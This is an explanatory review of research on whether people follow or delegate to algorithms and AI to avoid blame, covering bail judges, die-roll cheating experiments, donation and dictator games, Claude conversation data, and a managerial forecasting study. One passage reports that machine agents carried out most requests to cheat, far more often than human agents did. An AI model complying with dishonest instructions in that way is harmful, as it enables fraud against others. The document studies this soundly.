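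A second comparison included only defendants near the cut-off. Defendants who scored 13 were recommended for lenient bail and those who scored 14 were not, although their predicted risk was almost the same. After the law took effect, scoring 13 instead of 14 raised the chance of lenient bail by 12.7 percentage points. The recommendation did not cause all of this increase, because the judge was also told that the defendant's risk was "moderate" instead of "high", and defendants just below the cut-off were less likely to have a felony conviction. But both differences already existed before the law, when the gap in lenient bail was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that gap leaves an increase of 6.2 percentage points, on a base of 16%.

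The law also required officers to include the risk level in the call, which had been optional before June 2011, so part of the effect may have come from judges receiving a new prediction along with the recommendation. Albright estimated how often this happened by comparing defendants on either side of the boundary between low and moderate risk, who had the same recommendation but different labels. The gap in lenient bail between them was 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. After this correction, the recommendation itself raised lenient bail by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points, or 30% to 40%, for defendants near the cut-off for the recommendation.

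The lower end of this range is uncertain because Albright had less than three months of data from before the law, and the range uses her central estimates and leaves out their sampling error. The lower end also depends heavily on the 80% figure. If judges had used the levels in only half of cases, the same calculation would put it at about zero.

Her other check avoids this problem by looking at defendants who were accused only of misdemeanours and had a score of 0, about 7% of all cases. Any judge could tell that they were low risk, so the label added almost no information. Lenient bail still rose by 14 to 15 percentage points for them, from a base of 66%. Better predictions can't easily explain this rise.

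Earlier drafts gave other figures. In March 2024, Albright (2024) put the increase for marginal cases at 50%, while a working-paper version of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* put it at 40%. Both drafts referred to "reputational cover", whereas the April 2025 version refers to reduced liability. In an undated abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website, Albright writes more broadly of "changing the cost of certain decisions", which would also include burdens unrelated to blame, such as the trouble of justifying an exception.

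### Differences by race

The March 2024 draft also compared Black and white defendants. Before the law took effect, judges gave lenient bail to 31% of white defendants and 30% of Black defendants with low or moderate risk scores. The recommendation raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants, opening a gap between people with identical scores and recommendations.

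Most of the gap came from differences between judges. Over half of Kentucky's counties had fewer than 5% Black defendants. A handful had more than 30%, and judges there responded less to the recommendation. When Albright estimated each judge's response separately, the racial difference shrank by three quarters and was no longer statistically significant. Judges whose share of Black defendants was 10 points higher responded 4.1 points less on average.

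She suggests that elected judges expected less "political cover" in racially mixed places, which in the model means a smaller s. But she had no measure of how much cover the judges expected, and the relationship was no longer statistically significant once she controlled for whether a county was rural. Urban and rural judges may differ in many ways unrelated to blame. The April 2025 version omits these results.

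### Other explanations for the Kentucky result

Albright's evidence is much better at ruling out new predictions as the explanation than at showing that judges wanted protection from blame. Several other motives would also have made judges more lenient towards exactly the defendants the law named.

One possible explanation is that the law drew judges' attention to leniency, an effect that tends to fade. This is more plausible than the idea that it made them think more about risk levels they had previously half ignored, because high-risk defendants should then have fared worse, and their rate of lenient bail hardly moved. The Intercept (2020) reported a 13-point rise in releases without bail money in the months after the change, and Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices* reports that more than half of that gain had gone by 2016. The decline may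 have been a novelty effect, but Kentucky also adopted a different risk tool in July 2013 and gave judges more room to ignore recommendations, which could also have contributed.

Judges may also have been accepting a default, since leniency became the standard choice and a judge who wanted money bail had to say why. Saying "flight risk" takes little effort, but the calls lasted only a few minutes, and judges may have saved their objections for the cases they cared about. This explanation partly overlaps with avoiding blame, because others can later criticise the reason a judge gives.

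The results for misdemeanour defendants with a score of 0 fit the default explanation better than the cover explanation. A judge who thinks a defendant is very likely to behave has little to fear from releasing him, and so little use for cover. In the example above, cover changes the decision only when the judge's confidence is between 75% and 83%. Yet these defendants gained about as many percentage points as the rest. Albright expects cover to matter across the whole range of scores, and it could if judges feared blame enough to worry about even a small chance of misconduct. With B = 40 instead of 4, cover would matter when confidence was between about 95% and 98%. If judges didn't fear blame that much, it looks as if many had been asking for money out of habit, and the law gave them a reason to stop.

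The authority of official guidance is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. A judge may follow a recommendation from the legislature because she thinks elected lawmakers have the right to set bail policy. Albright compares the recommendations to sentencing guidelines, and cites research by Bushway, Owens and Piehl in which miscalculated guideline recommendations still influenced sentences. She also cites a report that judges in New York said they released people only "because the law forced them to". Those judges may have been shifting blame or giving their true reason.

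Even if she is right about cover, the legislature's authority limits what we can conclude from the Kentucky result. Albright told McKay that some of the blame for a lenient choice may pass to the legislature, which set the recommendation, so none had to fall on the checklist itself. The manager's forecasting software has no legislature behind it, and the Kentucky result can't show whether her director would accept the software in place of one.

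### Elections as a test of the blame motive

A better test would vary how much blame people expect while keeping the advice the same, as elections roughly do. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, judges standing for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. The rate of pretrial misconduct changed little, so the extra compliance did not noticeably improve the decisions.

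This is better evidence for a blame motive than the Kentucky study, because exposure to blame varies with the date of an election, while defaults and the authority of the guidance don't obviously do so. It is weaker evidence that the recommendation mattered, because a judge who fears voters has reason to detain high-risk defendants with or without a recommendation.

The model can separate the two effects. When the system recommends detention, the visible mistake is to override it and release someone who then offends. The judge follows if

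q > L / [2L + (1 + o)B]

where q is now the chance that the defendant would offend or miss court if released. With L = 1 and no blame at all, the threshold is 0.5. Setting B at 4 lowers it to 0.17, even if overriding the system adds no blame. Raising o to 0.5 as well lowers it only to 0.13. In this example, ordinary fear of releasing the wrong person does most of the work, and the extra blame for ignoring the system does little.

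People can still be blamed for ignoring a warning. Albright describes a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for his removal after a man released on low bail killed someone. The calls came partly because the bail did not match the man's risk assessment. The election study would isolate this kind of blame if it compared judges who saw a recommendation to detain a defendant with judges who saw only that defendant's record.

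### Judges often override algorithms

Judges often don't follow recommendations, although one would expect them to do so most of the time if recommendations offered such useful cover. The American Constitution Society (2018) reports that the release rate for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants in Kentucky would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had followed every recommendation. It rose by 4, from 63% to 67%. *Judging Risk* reports that a federal judge found local judges in Harris County, Texas, departed from the pretrial department's release recommendations as much as 66% of the time. In interviews published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the most common reason Pennsylvania judges gave for ignoring a sentencing tool was that it wasn't helpful.

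The 4-point rise is consistent with Albright's larger one because she measured whether judges required money, and some defendants who had to post money had always paid it and gone home. A recommendation can also have an effect even if judges often override it. If lenient bail rose from 31% to about 46%, Kentucky judges were still rejecting the recommendation in more than half of the cases it applied to. Cover makes people more willing to follow advice, but many may still reject it.

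The overrides do show that judges act on their own views, which raises the question of whether those views are any good. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges saw risk scores from 1 to 6, a recommendation to release or detain, and information that the algorithm did not use, such as signs of mental illness or a threat to a witness.

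In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall. The 54% figure counts against the view that judges use algorithms mainly as cover, because releasing a defendant against a recommendation to detain exposes a judge to more blame than any other choice. But the figure partly reflects which defendants could afford bail. The researchers counted a defendant as released if he paid his bail, so a judge who set a high bail in the hope of keeping him in jail could still appear to have overridden the algorithm.

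The accuracy of these decisions is hard to measure because nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released. Comparing a judge who releases 90% of defendants with an algorithm that releases 80% would also be unfair. Angelova and colleagues therefore estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants as each judge, starting with those it scored as safest. They estimated the missing outcomes using the court's nearly random assignment of cases to judges working the same shifts. Some judges released almost everyone below a given score, so the researchers extrapolated from those judges' results to a release rate of 100% to estimate how all defendants below that score would have behaved.

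At the same release rates, the judges' decisions led to a misconduct rate 2.4 percentage points (15%) higher than the algorithm's. About 69% of the judges did worse than a rule that released people at random. An estimated 90% did worse than the algorithm and the other 10% did better, and Angelova and colleagues report the same split in the version for the *Review of Economic Studies*.

The results were similar when Angelova and colleagues counted only violent offences, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. This suggests that the judges were not simply accepting more missed court dates in exchange for less violent crime. The better judges deferred to the algorithm no more often than the others, but they seem to have made better use of the information it lacked. In a survey, they gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and a defendant's finances,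 while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race.

These findings suggest that q, the person's own estimate in the model of how likely the advice is to be right, may be far too low. Most judges in this city would have done better, on average, to follow recommendations they disagreed with, even if they did so only to protect themselves. Whether strategic trust leads to more errors depends on how justified the person's doubts about the advice are.

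Fear can also make people less likely to follow advice. The weaker judges became much more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. The algorithm still recommended releasing these low-risk defendants, and detaining them did not detectably reduce misconduct. Albright suggests that such events increase public scrutiny, which gives judges more to lose from a lenient mistake. Alternatively, a vivid case may have made the next defendant seem more dangerous.

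## Delegating to AI a decision one could make alone

The bail judges could agree with an algorithm or override it, but they couldn't delegate the decision to it. Other researchers have let people delegate, mostly in online experiments with small sums of money, and compared what people do alone with what they do through a machine.

Delegation looks like a clearer sign than compliance that someone wants to escape responsibility, because the person gives up the choice altogether. But delegating also saves effort, and some people may be curious about the machine. The participants in these experiments did not have to answer to a director or voters afterwards, so if they used an AI to shed responsibility, they were mostly protecting their self-image. The forecasting manager may also want to protect hers, but she worries mainly about what her director will think.

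### Delegating to another person

Economists first studied this kind of delegation between people. In 2012, Bartling and Fischbacher showed that some people prefer to let someone else make a moral decision, and that third parties punish them less for a selfish outcome when they do. Suppose a woman can split some money evenly, keep most of it, or let a partner who would share in her gain decide for her. If she lets him decide, she still has a good idea of what he will choose.

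Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) studied a different excuse, not knowing the consequences. People often divide money fairly when they can see how each option affects the other person, but many choose selfishly when they can avoid finding out. Economists say such a situation gives people "moral wiggle room", because it allows an innocent explanation for a selfish choice.

An AI could serve either purpose. It can take over the decision as a partner would, and *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) argues that people know so little about how well AI makes moral decisions that they can believe whatever suits them.

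### Reporting die rolls through a machine

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) used a standard test of honesty. Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and reported each one, earning one cent for a reported 1, two cents for a 2 and so on. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents. Someone who reported ten sixes earned 60.

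In the first study, 152 of the 597 participants reported the rolls themselves. The others had to report through a simple program, which they instructed in one of three ways. Some wrote rules stating which number the program should report for each face of the die. Others chose one of three sets of example reports to train it on: one honest, one in which every report was a six, and one that exaggerated some rolls. The last group set a goal on a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". A second study repeated the experiment but let people choose whether to use the program.

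| How participants reported | Honest (approximate) | 95% interval, compulsory delegation | 95% interval, optional delegation | Honest if everyone chose at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% | 90–98% | 93–99% | Almost nobody |
| Explicit rules | 75% | 67–81% | 67–84% | Almost nobody |
| Training data | 50% | 43–60% | 37–58% | 33% |
| A goal on the dial | 12–16% | 8–19% | 10–25% | 14% |

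The last column is a reason for caution about the most striking figure, the low rate of honesty among people who used the dial. Köbis and colleagues counted these people as honest only if they chose the "maximize accuracy" end, so someone who set the dial at random would count as honest one time in seven. The low rate could in principle mean that people didn't understand the dial, but random settings would also put only one person in seven at the "maximize profit" end. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, between a third and a half of the dishonest participants cheated to the fullest extent, which is at least 28% of everyone who used the dial. Köbis and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared the reported rolls instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest, and when they reworded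 the dial's labels.

Profit can't explain the differences between the groups, because everyone could earn the same extra 25 cents by cheating. People were more willing to take the money when they didn't have to spell out the lie. *Tempted to cheat?*, an interview about the research from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, compares the dial to telling someone to "minimize my tax burden" and deliberately ignoring how they do it.

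This doesn't explain why a quarter of the people who wrote explicit rules cheated, when only one in 20 did so when reporting the rolls themselves. A rule that turns every 1 into a 6 is as clearly a lie as typing the 6 oneself. Köbis and colleagues had not expected the drop in honesty. People may have cheated more simply because the machine would make the false report. Or they may have treated the table of rules as a puzzle about how to earn the most, and not thought of filling it in as lying.

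The researchers also asked participants how guilty and how responsible they felt and how much they feared punishment, but found no clear interpretation of the answers. Vague instructions lead to more cheating, plausibly because people feel less responsible, but the answers don't confirm that explanation.

### When people can choose whether to delegate

The second study, with 801 participants, is more relevant to people who could decide alone. Before choosing, participants watched a video showing how they would instruct the program. Köbis and colleagues predicted that more people would delegate if they could use training data or the dial, because these offered a better excuse. Instead, about half delegated in every group (104 of 195 with explicit rules, 103 of 201 with training data and 99 of 200 with the dial).

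About half of people delegated whichever interface they were given, which is evidence against the idea that people seek out a machine to excuse their cheating. Those who delegated cheated more when the instructions were vague, at about the same rates as people who had been given no choice, but people weren't more likely to delegate when vague instructions gave them a better excuse. The even split looks more like indifference about who does a dull task, and Köbis and colleagues themselves describe people as largely undecided. Perhaps some people noticed the excuse only once they were using the dial, though the video had already shown it to them.

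In a third study, 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, once for a human agent and once for a chatbot, and also reported die rolls themselves. They said they had asked for cheating in about a quarter of their instructions, with no clear difference between human and machine agents. In a fourth study, participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, paying 35% of the declared amount as a tax that went to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted a machine to declare 82.9% of their income and a human agent 85.0%. If delegating to a machine relieves guilt more than delegating to a person does, the difference was small here.

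Machines carried out about 95% of the requests for full cheating in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task, while human agents carried out only 25% to 40%, even though refusing cost them money. So even someone who would feel no guilt about cheating has a good reason to delegate it to a machine, which will probably obey. In a supplementary study, participants chose agents based on their past reports. They preferred dishonest agents of both kinds and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person, but profit is enough to explain these choices.

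After the third and fourth studies, 74% of participants said that they would rather do the task themselves in future. This preference was strongest among honest participants, but most of those who had cheated shared it. If delegating had eased the cheaters' guilt, one would expect more of them to want to delegate again. But they may have felt little guilt to begin with, since the die-roll task involved only a few cents.

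### Delegating a donation

In these experiments, people who cheat through a machine also get paid more, which complicates the results. Hüholt and Szech removed this incentive by having participants choose between two real donations and paying them nothing extra for either. One was $5 to the Against Malaria Foundation for a mosquito net that would protect one child. The other was $7 to Helen Keller International for vitamin A supplements for seven children. If a participant did nothing for 20 seconds, the first donation went ahead. The researchers carried out the decisions of one participant in ten.

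Before choosing, half of the participants could delegate the decision to an AI, and the other half could delegate it to another participant, whose own choice would then count for both. The researchers said nothing about how the AI worked. People who delegated never learned which charity received the money.

In the first study, with 800 participants who were mostly students in Karlsruhe, 17% delegated to the AI and 6.75% to the other person. In a second study, with about 4,800 people from Germany and the United States, the rates were 27.8% and 18.3%.

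Convenience explains why some people delegated, but not why more of them chose the AI, because delegating to a person saved just as much effort. Curiosity is also an unlikely explanation, since nobody found out what the AI had decided. The two main remaining explanations are that people thought the AI would choose better, or that they found it easier to leave the responsibility with a machine.

The reasons participants gave in the first study favour the first possibility. Of those who delegated to the AI, 44% wrote that it would make a better decision and 19% that they wanted to hand over responsibility. For those who delegated to a person, the figures were 4% and 44%. Because about 68 people delegated to the AI and only 27 to a person, the numbers who mentioned responsibility were almost the same, at 13 and 12. The AI's additional appeal came mostly from the 30 people who said it would decide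 better, compared with one who said that about the human.

Hüholt and Szech reply that this belief may itself be an excuse, since people who want to avoid a hard choice have a reason to think highly of an AI that will make it for them. To test this, they varied whether the donation in the second study was real or hypothetical, and asked all participants to rate AI's ability to make such decisions from 1 to 5.

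| | Delegated, real donation | Delegated, hypothetical donation | AI's ability, real | AI's ability, hypothetical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could delegate to an AI | 29.7% | 25.9% | 2.81 | 2.63 |
| Could delegate to a person | 15.9% | 20.7% | 2.47 | 2.47 |

People who could delegate to the AI rated its ability higher when the donation was real, while ratings from people who could delegate only to another person didn't change. Because people were randomly assigned to these groups, their earlier opinions of AI can't easily explain this. Hüholt and Szech conclude that a real burden led people to inflate their view of the AI to justify using it.

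However, participants might rate the AI higher and delegate to it more often when donations are real without deceiving themselves. If they learn that a university will let an AI allocate real donations, they can reasonably infer that the researchers think it is competent. They have less reason to infer this when the donations are imaginary. The average rating also changed by only 0.18 of a point, and even the highest average was below the middle of the scale.

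Hüholt and Szech also wrongly predicted that an AI would be more attractive as a scapegoat when every option was bad for someone else. Steffel and colleagues had found that people delegate more to other people in such cases. In Hüholt and Szech's first study, half the participants had to choose which of two donation vouchers to destroy, and the other half had to choose which charity would receive a donation. In the first group, 16.2% delegated to the AI, compared with 17.7% in the second.

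In the second study, people who delegated reported feeling less responsible than those who decided themselves. The difference averaged 0.76 points on a five-point scale and was 0.24 points larger when the delegate was an AI. This fits the idea that people shift responsibility by delegating, but Hüholt and Szech acknowledge that people who already felt or wanted less responsibility may have been more likely to delegate. They also cite interviews by Freisinger and Schneider (2024) about a hypothetical layoff decision, in which relief from responsibility was the main reason people gave for using AI.

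The donation experiments are good evidence that people prefer an AI to a stranger for a decision like this. They also show that some people delegate to avoid responsibility, since some participants gave that as their reason. They are weaker evidence that avoiding responsibility explains the preference for AI, because that explanation depends on treating a belief in the AI's judgement as an excuse.

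### ChatGPT in a dictator game

A better test would make delegation inconvenient, so that people choose it only for reasons other than convenience. Tontrup and Sprigman, in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, did this with a dictator game, in which each participant divided $10 with a recipient who had to accept the division. Participants could involve ChatGPT in the decision, but this made the experiment take much longer. ChatGPT then carried out the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code.

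About 35% of participants involved ChatGPT despite the delay, and they gave the recipient significantly less. Convenience can't explain this, and neither can greed alone, because a participant who only wanted more money could have kept it immediately. Curiosity might explain why participants involved ChatGPT, but it doesn't readily explain why they then gave less.

Someone who has put up with a long delay might also feel entitled to a larger share. Tontrup and Sprigman's control condition helps address this objection. In it, an ordinary computer program replaced ChatGPT and followed the same procedure. The program put the same distance between participants and the recipient, but participants had little reason to see it as an agent that could bear responsibility.

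Two other results support the paper's explanation that participants involved ChatGPT to share responsibility. Participants with a more generous disposition were more likely to involve it, although they would normally be expected to give more. They should feel worse about keeping the money, so they have more to gain from sharing the responsibility. Participants who thought ChatGPT was more responsible for the transfer were also more likely to involve it.

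This last result is only a correlation. A person might use ChatGPT for some other reason and then tell herself that it was partly responsible. Generous people may also take the decision more seriously and want help with it, although that explanation doesn't fit well with the smaller transfers. Still, this experiment comes closest, among those with optional delegation, to showing that people will give up time to share responsibility with an AI.

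Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022) varied responsibility more directly in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality*. Participants' choices were used to train an algorithm, and the experiment changed how much each person's choices affected what the algorithm did. Participants chose selfishly more often when the algorithm learned from many people and each person had little influence on it. This supports the idea that people behave worse when they share responsibility for what a machine does. However, these participants were providing training data, while the manager is deciding whether to hand her decision to a machine.

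### Delegation when other people respond

The recipient in a dictator game can't do anything about the result, but in many real decisions other people can react to the use of an AI, which affects whether an AI is worth using as a scapegoat.

In *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) had 2,905 people play five two-player games that tested fairness, trust, cooperation and coordination. One player in each pair had access to ChatGPT, and in some groups could choose to let it play for them.

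Players delegated to ChatGPT 38% of the time when they knew their partner could tell and respond differently, and 42% of the time when they knew their partner couldn't tell. Players who want to direct blame at an AI should delegate more when their partner can tell, because the partner can't blame the AI without knowing it made the decision.

Players had good reason to hide that they had delegated. Partners who knew made less cooperative and less generous choices towards ChatGPT than towards a human, which lowered the average score on an index of such choices from 0.71 to 0.63. Participants also rated open delegation as slightly less appropriate than hidden delegation. Some players may still have wanted a scapegoat, but for players as a group that wish didn't outweigh the drawbacks of delegating openly. In the model of the manager's choice, these partners correspond to the director who blames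 the manager for consulting the software at all.

Delegation can also make people more cooperative. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and Suchon studied a game in which group members contribute to a shared target and risk a collective loss if they miss it. Groups cooperated more and succeeded more often when participants let an artificial agent play for them. The benefit was smaller in groups that mixed humans and agents. Participants wrongly expected the agents to contribute less than people would.

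Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that delegating works as a commitment device. A person playing for herself may be tempted to hold back in a later round, or may stop contributing because somebody else did, but she can't do either once an agent is playing for her. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, a 2026 review, adds that delegation also reduces emotional reactions to what others do. Here people give up control in a way that helps them keep to a decision, which is close to the opposite of avoiding responsibility for it. However, reporting on later research with such games, VUB writes that agents can amplify people's social intentions without ensuring that the group succeeds.

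Terrucha and Köbis have since compared several games in one research programme designed for 3,200 participants. Their research centre, RC Trust (2026), has described the first results. Participants played for themselves, had to delegate to an AI, or could choose whether to delegate. Those who delegated controlled the AI by writing rules, setting goals, choosing training data or writing prompts.

Delegation made people more generous in the dictator game but less cooperative in three others: the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both lose if both defect; the stag hunt, in which cooperation gives the best outcome but only if both players cooperate; and the snowdrift game, in which each player would prefer the other to do the work but both suffer if nobody does. RC Trust gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

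Results from the dictator game are mixed, which is a problem for the view that delegating to AI generally makes selfishness easier. Players in this game don't have to guess what the other player will do, so if delegating reduces their sense of responsibility, the effect should be clearest here, as smaller gifts. Tontrup and Sprigman found smaller gifts, but Terrucha and Köbis found larger ones. One possible reason is that Terrucha and Köbis's participants had to instruct the agent in advance, which may have made them think about what a fair rule would be. But participants in the die-roll experiments also gave instructions in advance, and they cheated more. Perhaps sharing money and lying about a die roll are too different for delegation to affect them in the same way.

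Players' expectations of the other side are a simpler explanation for the fall in cooperation in three of the games. A player's best choice in those games depends on what she expects the other side to do, and people who expect artificial agents to be less cooperative, as participants did in the study by Fernández Domingos and colleagues, have less reason to cooperate themselves. In all four games, participants were also more likely to delegate again if delegating had earned them more than playing themselves, which looks like learning from profit and doesn't require a wish to avoid blame.

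### Chatbot users who hand over value judgements

Outside the laboratory, people usually delegate decisions without saying so, by asking a chatbot what to do and then doing it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. According to Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked at the time of the study, the conversations came from one week in December 2025.

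The researchers looked for three risks, using an automated tool that rates and summarises conversations without showing people the text. Two of the risks concern delegation. "Value judgment distortion potential" means that a user leaves moral judgements to the AI, for example by asking whether her partner is a bad person and getting a verdict. "Action distortion potential" means that a user hands the AI decisions or actions that depend on her values. Both terms include "potential" because the researchers usually couldn't see what a user valued or what she did afterwards.

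Severe cases were rare. The Decoder reports them in one in 2,100 conversations for value judgements and one in 6,000 for actions, which would be about 700 and 250 conversations in the sample. Milder cases occurred in one in 50 to one in 70 conversations. Sharma and colleagues found the highest rates in personal matters such as relationships.

Some users repeatedly asked Claude for romantic messages to send, with requests like "what should I say" or "give me the script". Claude told them the exact wording, which emojis to use and how many hours to wait before replying, and the users appeared to send the messages with little or no change. Others treated Claude as an authority, asking its permission for basic decisions and telling it "you know better than me".

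These people handed over decisions they could have made alone, and no experimenter had set up the choice. But we can't tell from the conversations why they did it. Someone who asks for a script may be nervous, short of time or convinced that Claude writes better than she does. The recipient usually won't know that Claude wrote the message, so using Claude doesn't protect the sender from blame if it goes badly, unless the sender mentions it. Relief from having to decide is therefore a more plausible motive than protection from blame.

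Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential of this kind. Sharma and colleagues suggest this could reflect "a robust human desire to defer", but it could also mean that people like confident answers, or answers that agree with them. Such conversations became more common in feedback data from late 2024 to late 2025, but the researchers can't say whether people's behaviour changed or different people were sending feedback.

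Some users who sent messages that Claude had drafted later told it they regretted doing so, writing things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". "It wasn't me" would be an excuse if they said it to an angry partner, but since they said it to the chatbot that wrote the message, it sounds more like they wish they had decided for themselves.

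## How the chance to share blame changes compliance with AI advice

The forecasting manager takes advice but keeps the decision, and she may follow the advice more closely if the advisor can take some of the blame. In 2006 Bonaccio and Dalal proposed that motives such as sharing responsibility "become salient only in the case of human advisors". If they were right, she might follow a colleague she doubts to protect herself, but she would have no such reason to follow software. Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch tested the idea in *Managerial advice-taking* (2023), with working managers and a task much like hers.

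### A forecast that managers could hide behind

Aschauer and colleagues recruited 225 managers in Germany, Austria and Switzerland who each controlled a budget and supervised at least one person. Each played the head of a business unit that makes walking aids and had to decide how many to produce in the coming year. An advisor recommended a figure, which the manager could adjust. Some managers read that the advisor was a human marketing expert, others that it was an AI specialised in forecasting. They all saw the same sales history and recommendation.

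The recommendation was bad on purpose. The researchers produced it with simple exponential smoothing, which averages the previous year's sales and the previous year's forecast:

forecast = 0.7 × last year's sales + 0.3 × last year's forecast

Averaging past sales gives good forecasts when sales vary around a constant level. Here, sales grew by 5% a year, apart from random variation, and an average of past figures always lags behind growth. Without the random variation, the forecast would settle at about 7% too low. The researchers chose data that produced larger errors than that, and the managers saw five years of these errors before deciding.

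Managers earned €1.25 for taking part, and a perfect forecast would have added €0.67. If a forecast missed by more than 10%, the board would question the manager's competence, and she would have to write a justification of at least 200 characters, about two sentences. Some managers had a blamable advisor, and they would not have to write anything if they left its recommendation unchanged, however wrong it was. In the earlier model of the bench manager's choice, this exemption sets s, the share of blame that following the advice removes, to 1.

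The analysis covers the 143 managers who answered every comprehension question correctly. Aschauer and colleagues measured compliance by the size of the adjustment, as a percentage of the recommended figure, so a smaller adjustment means more compliance. The bench manager, who submitted 130 when the software recommended 140, adjusted the figure by about 7%.

| Advisor | Exempt if forecast unchanged | Managers | Average adjustment | Average forecast error |
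|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing expert | No | 43 | 5.05% | 16.98% |
| Marketing expert | Yes | 23 | 2.76% | 18.40% |
| AI | No | 44 | 5.18% | 16.96% |
| AI | Yes | 33 | 5.99% | 16.97% |

When the advisor was a human expert, the exemption cut managers' average adjustment to the forecast by almost half (p = 0.008). With the AI, managers who had the exemption adjusted the forecast slightly more than those who didn't. The evidence that the exemption worked differently for the two advisors is weaker (p = 0.059, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05). Managers therefore seem to have used the human expert's advice to protect themselves from blame, but there is no sign that, on average, they used the AI's advice this way.

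Following the expert to share blame may also have made forecasts worse. The average error rose from 16.98% to 18.40%, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.090 on a one-tailed test, which counts only a change in the predicted direction, and about 0.18 on a two-tailed test). At the experiment's rates of pay, the extra error cost each manager at most about five cents. The managers were weighing that loss against having to write two sentences, so they had less at stake than a real manager, who might be weighing her bonus against her reputation.

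Two features of the design make the averages hard to interpret. The exemption was all or nothing, so a manager who changed the forecast by even 1% lost it. Most forecasts also missed by far more than 10%, so a manager who made a small correction usually lost the exemption and still had to explain herself. The share of managers who left the forecast unchanged would therefore be a better measure of the blame motive than the average adjustment.

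The group sizes are a more serious problem. If the 225 managers started in four groups of about 56, around three quarters of those without the exemption passed the comprehension questions, compared with half of those who had it. The exemption made the rules more complicated, which probably explains the higher failure rate. The managers who remained in those groups may have been unusually careful readers, or unusually alert to a way of avoiding work. This selection could explain some of the drop from 5.05% to 2.76%.

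### Less responsibility without more compliance

The exemption reduced adjustments when the advisor was a human expert but not when it was an AI, although it saved the same amount of writing in both cases. Aschauer and colleagues therefore argue that the managers with the human expert weren't simply avoiding writing. They also argue against a general dislike of algorithms as the explanation, because managers rated the two advisors as equally competent, trusted them equally and adjusted their forecasts equally when no exemption was available.

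The reply is good, but it also weakens their own explanation that managers expect superiors to be less willing to blame an AI. Superiors in the experiment had no say, because the rules guaranteed the exemption with either advisor. A manager who thought only about the consequences should therefore have treated the two advisors alike. Managers may have brought in habits from real offices, where a boss might not accept that the AI was wrong. The difference may also be partly due to chance, since only 23 managers had a human advisor they could blame.

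Managers who could blame their advisor rated themselves less responsible for the final figure than managers who could not, whether the advisor was human (p = 0.001) or an AI (p = 0.010). But those who could blame the AI adjusted its forecast as much as those who could not, so they showed diffusion of responsibility without strategic trust.

Bonaccio and Dalal's claim therefore fits these managers' behavior better than their feelings of responsibility. But the ratings may partly reflect the rules. A manager who has just read that she need not explain an unchanged forecast may report less responsibility for the forecast even if she then changes it.

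### AI advisors that people find easy to deal with

Aschauer and colleagues found one possible exception to the pattern for AI. They reasoned that an advisor that can listen, express itself and take criticism could defend its forecast to a manager's boss, so it would make a better scapegoat. After the forecast, managers rated how comfortable they felt interacting with the advisor, using items from a questionnaire on attitudes towards robots. The researchers treated these ratings as a measure of the advisor's social competence.

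Among managers who could blame the AI, those who gave it low ratings adjusted its forecast by 6.85% on average and had a forecast error of 15.85%. Those who gave it high ratings adjusted it by 4.48% on average and had an error of 18.94%. Aschauer and colleagues conclude that managers share responsibility with an AI if they consider it socially competent.

This evidence is weak. The key test, for whether social competence changed the exemption's effect differently with AI and human advisors, gave p = 0.071, and the difference in errors gave p = 0.076. The averages imply that only about 12 of the 33 managers were in the high-rating group. Their adjustment of 4.48% is also closer to the 5.18% of managers who had no exemption than to the 2.76% of those who could blame a human.

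These 12 managers changed the forecast more than the managers who could blame a human did, yet made worse forecasts. That is hard to explain unless some of them adjusted in the wrong direction, which would also have lost them their exemption. Their errors look more like poor forecasting than an attempt to use the AI to avoid blame.

Even a clearer difference would not establish the cause, because the researchers measured the AI's perceived social competence rather than randomly assigning it. Every manager with an AI advisor read the same description, so the differences in ratings came from the managers. People who are comfortable with machines may accept their recommendations for reasons unrelated to blame. A better test would randomly assign managers an AI that explains its forecast in conversation or one that only prints a number.

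### Choosing the advisor

These managers were assigned an advisor. In *Choosing between human and algorithmic advisors*, Gazit, Arazy and Hertz (2023) let 806 people choose between a human and an algorithm. Participants imagined making a medical or financial decision as a member of a committee or board. They rated how responsible each advisor was, then chose one. Some also read a disclaimer that made it harder to pass responsibility to the advisor.

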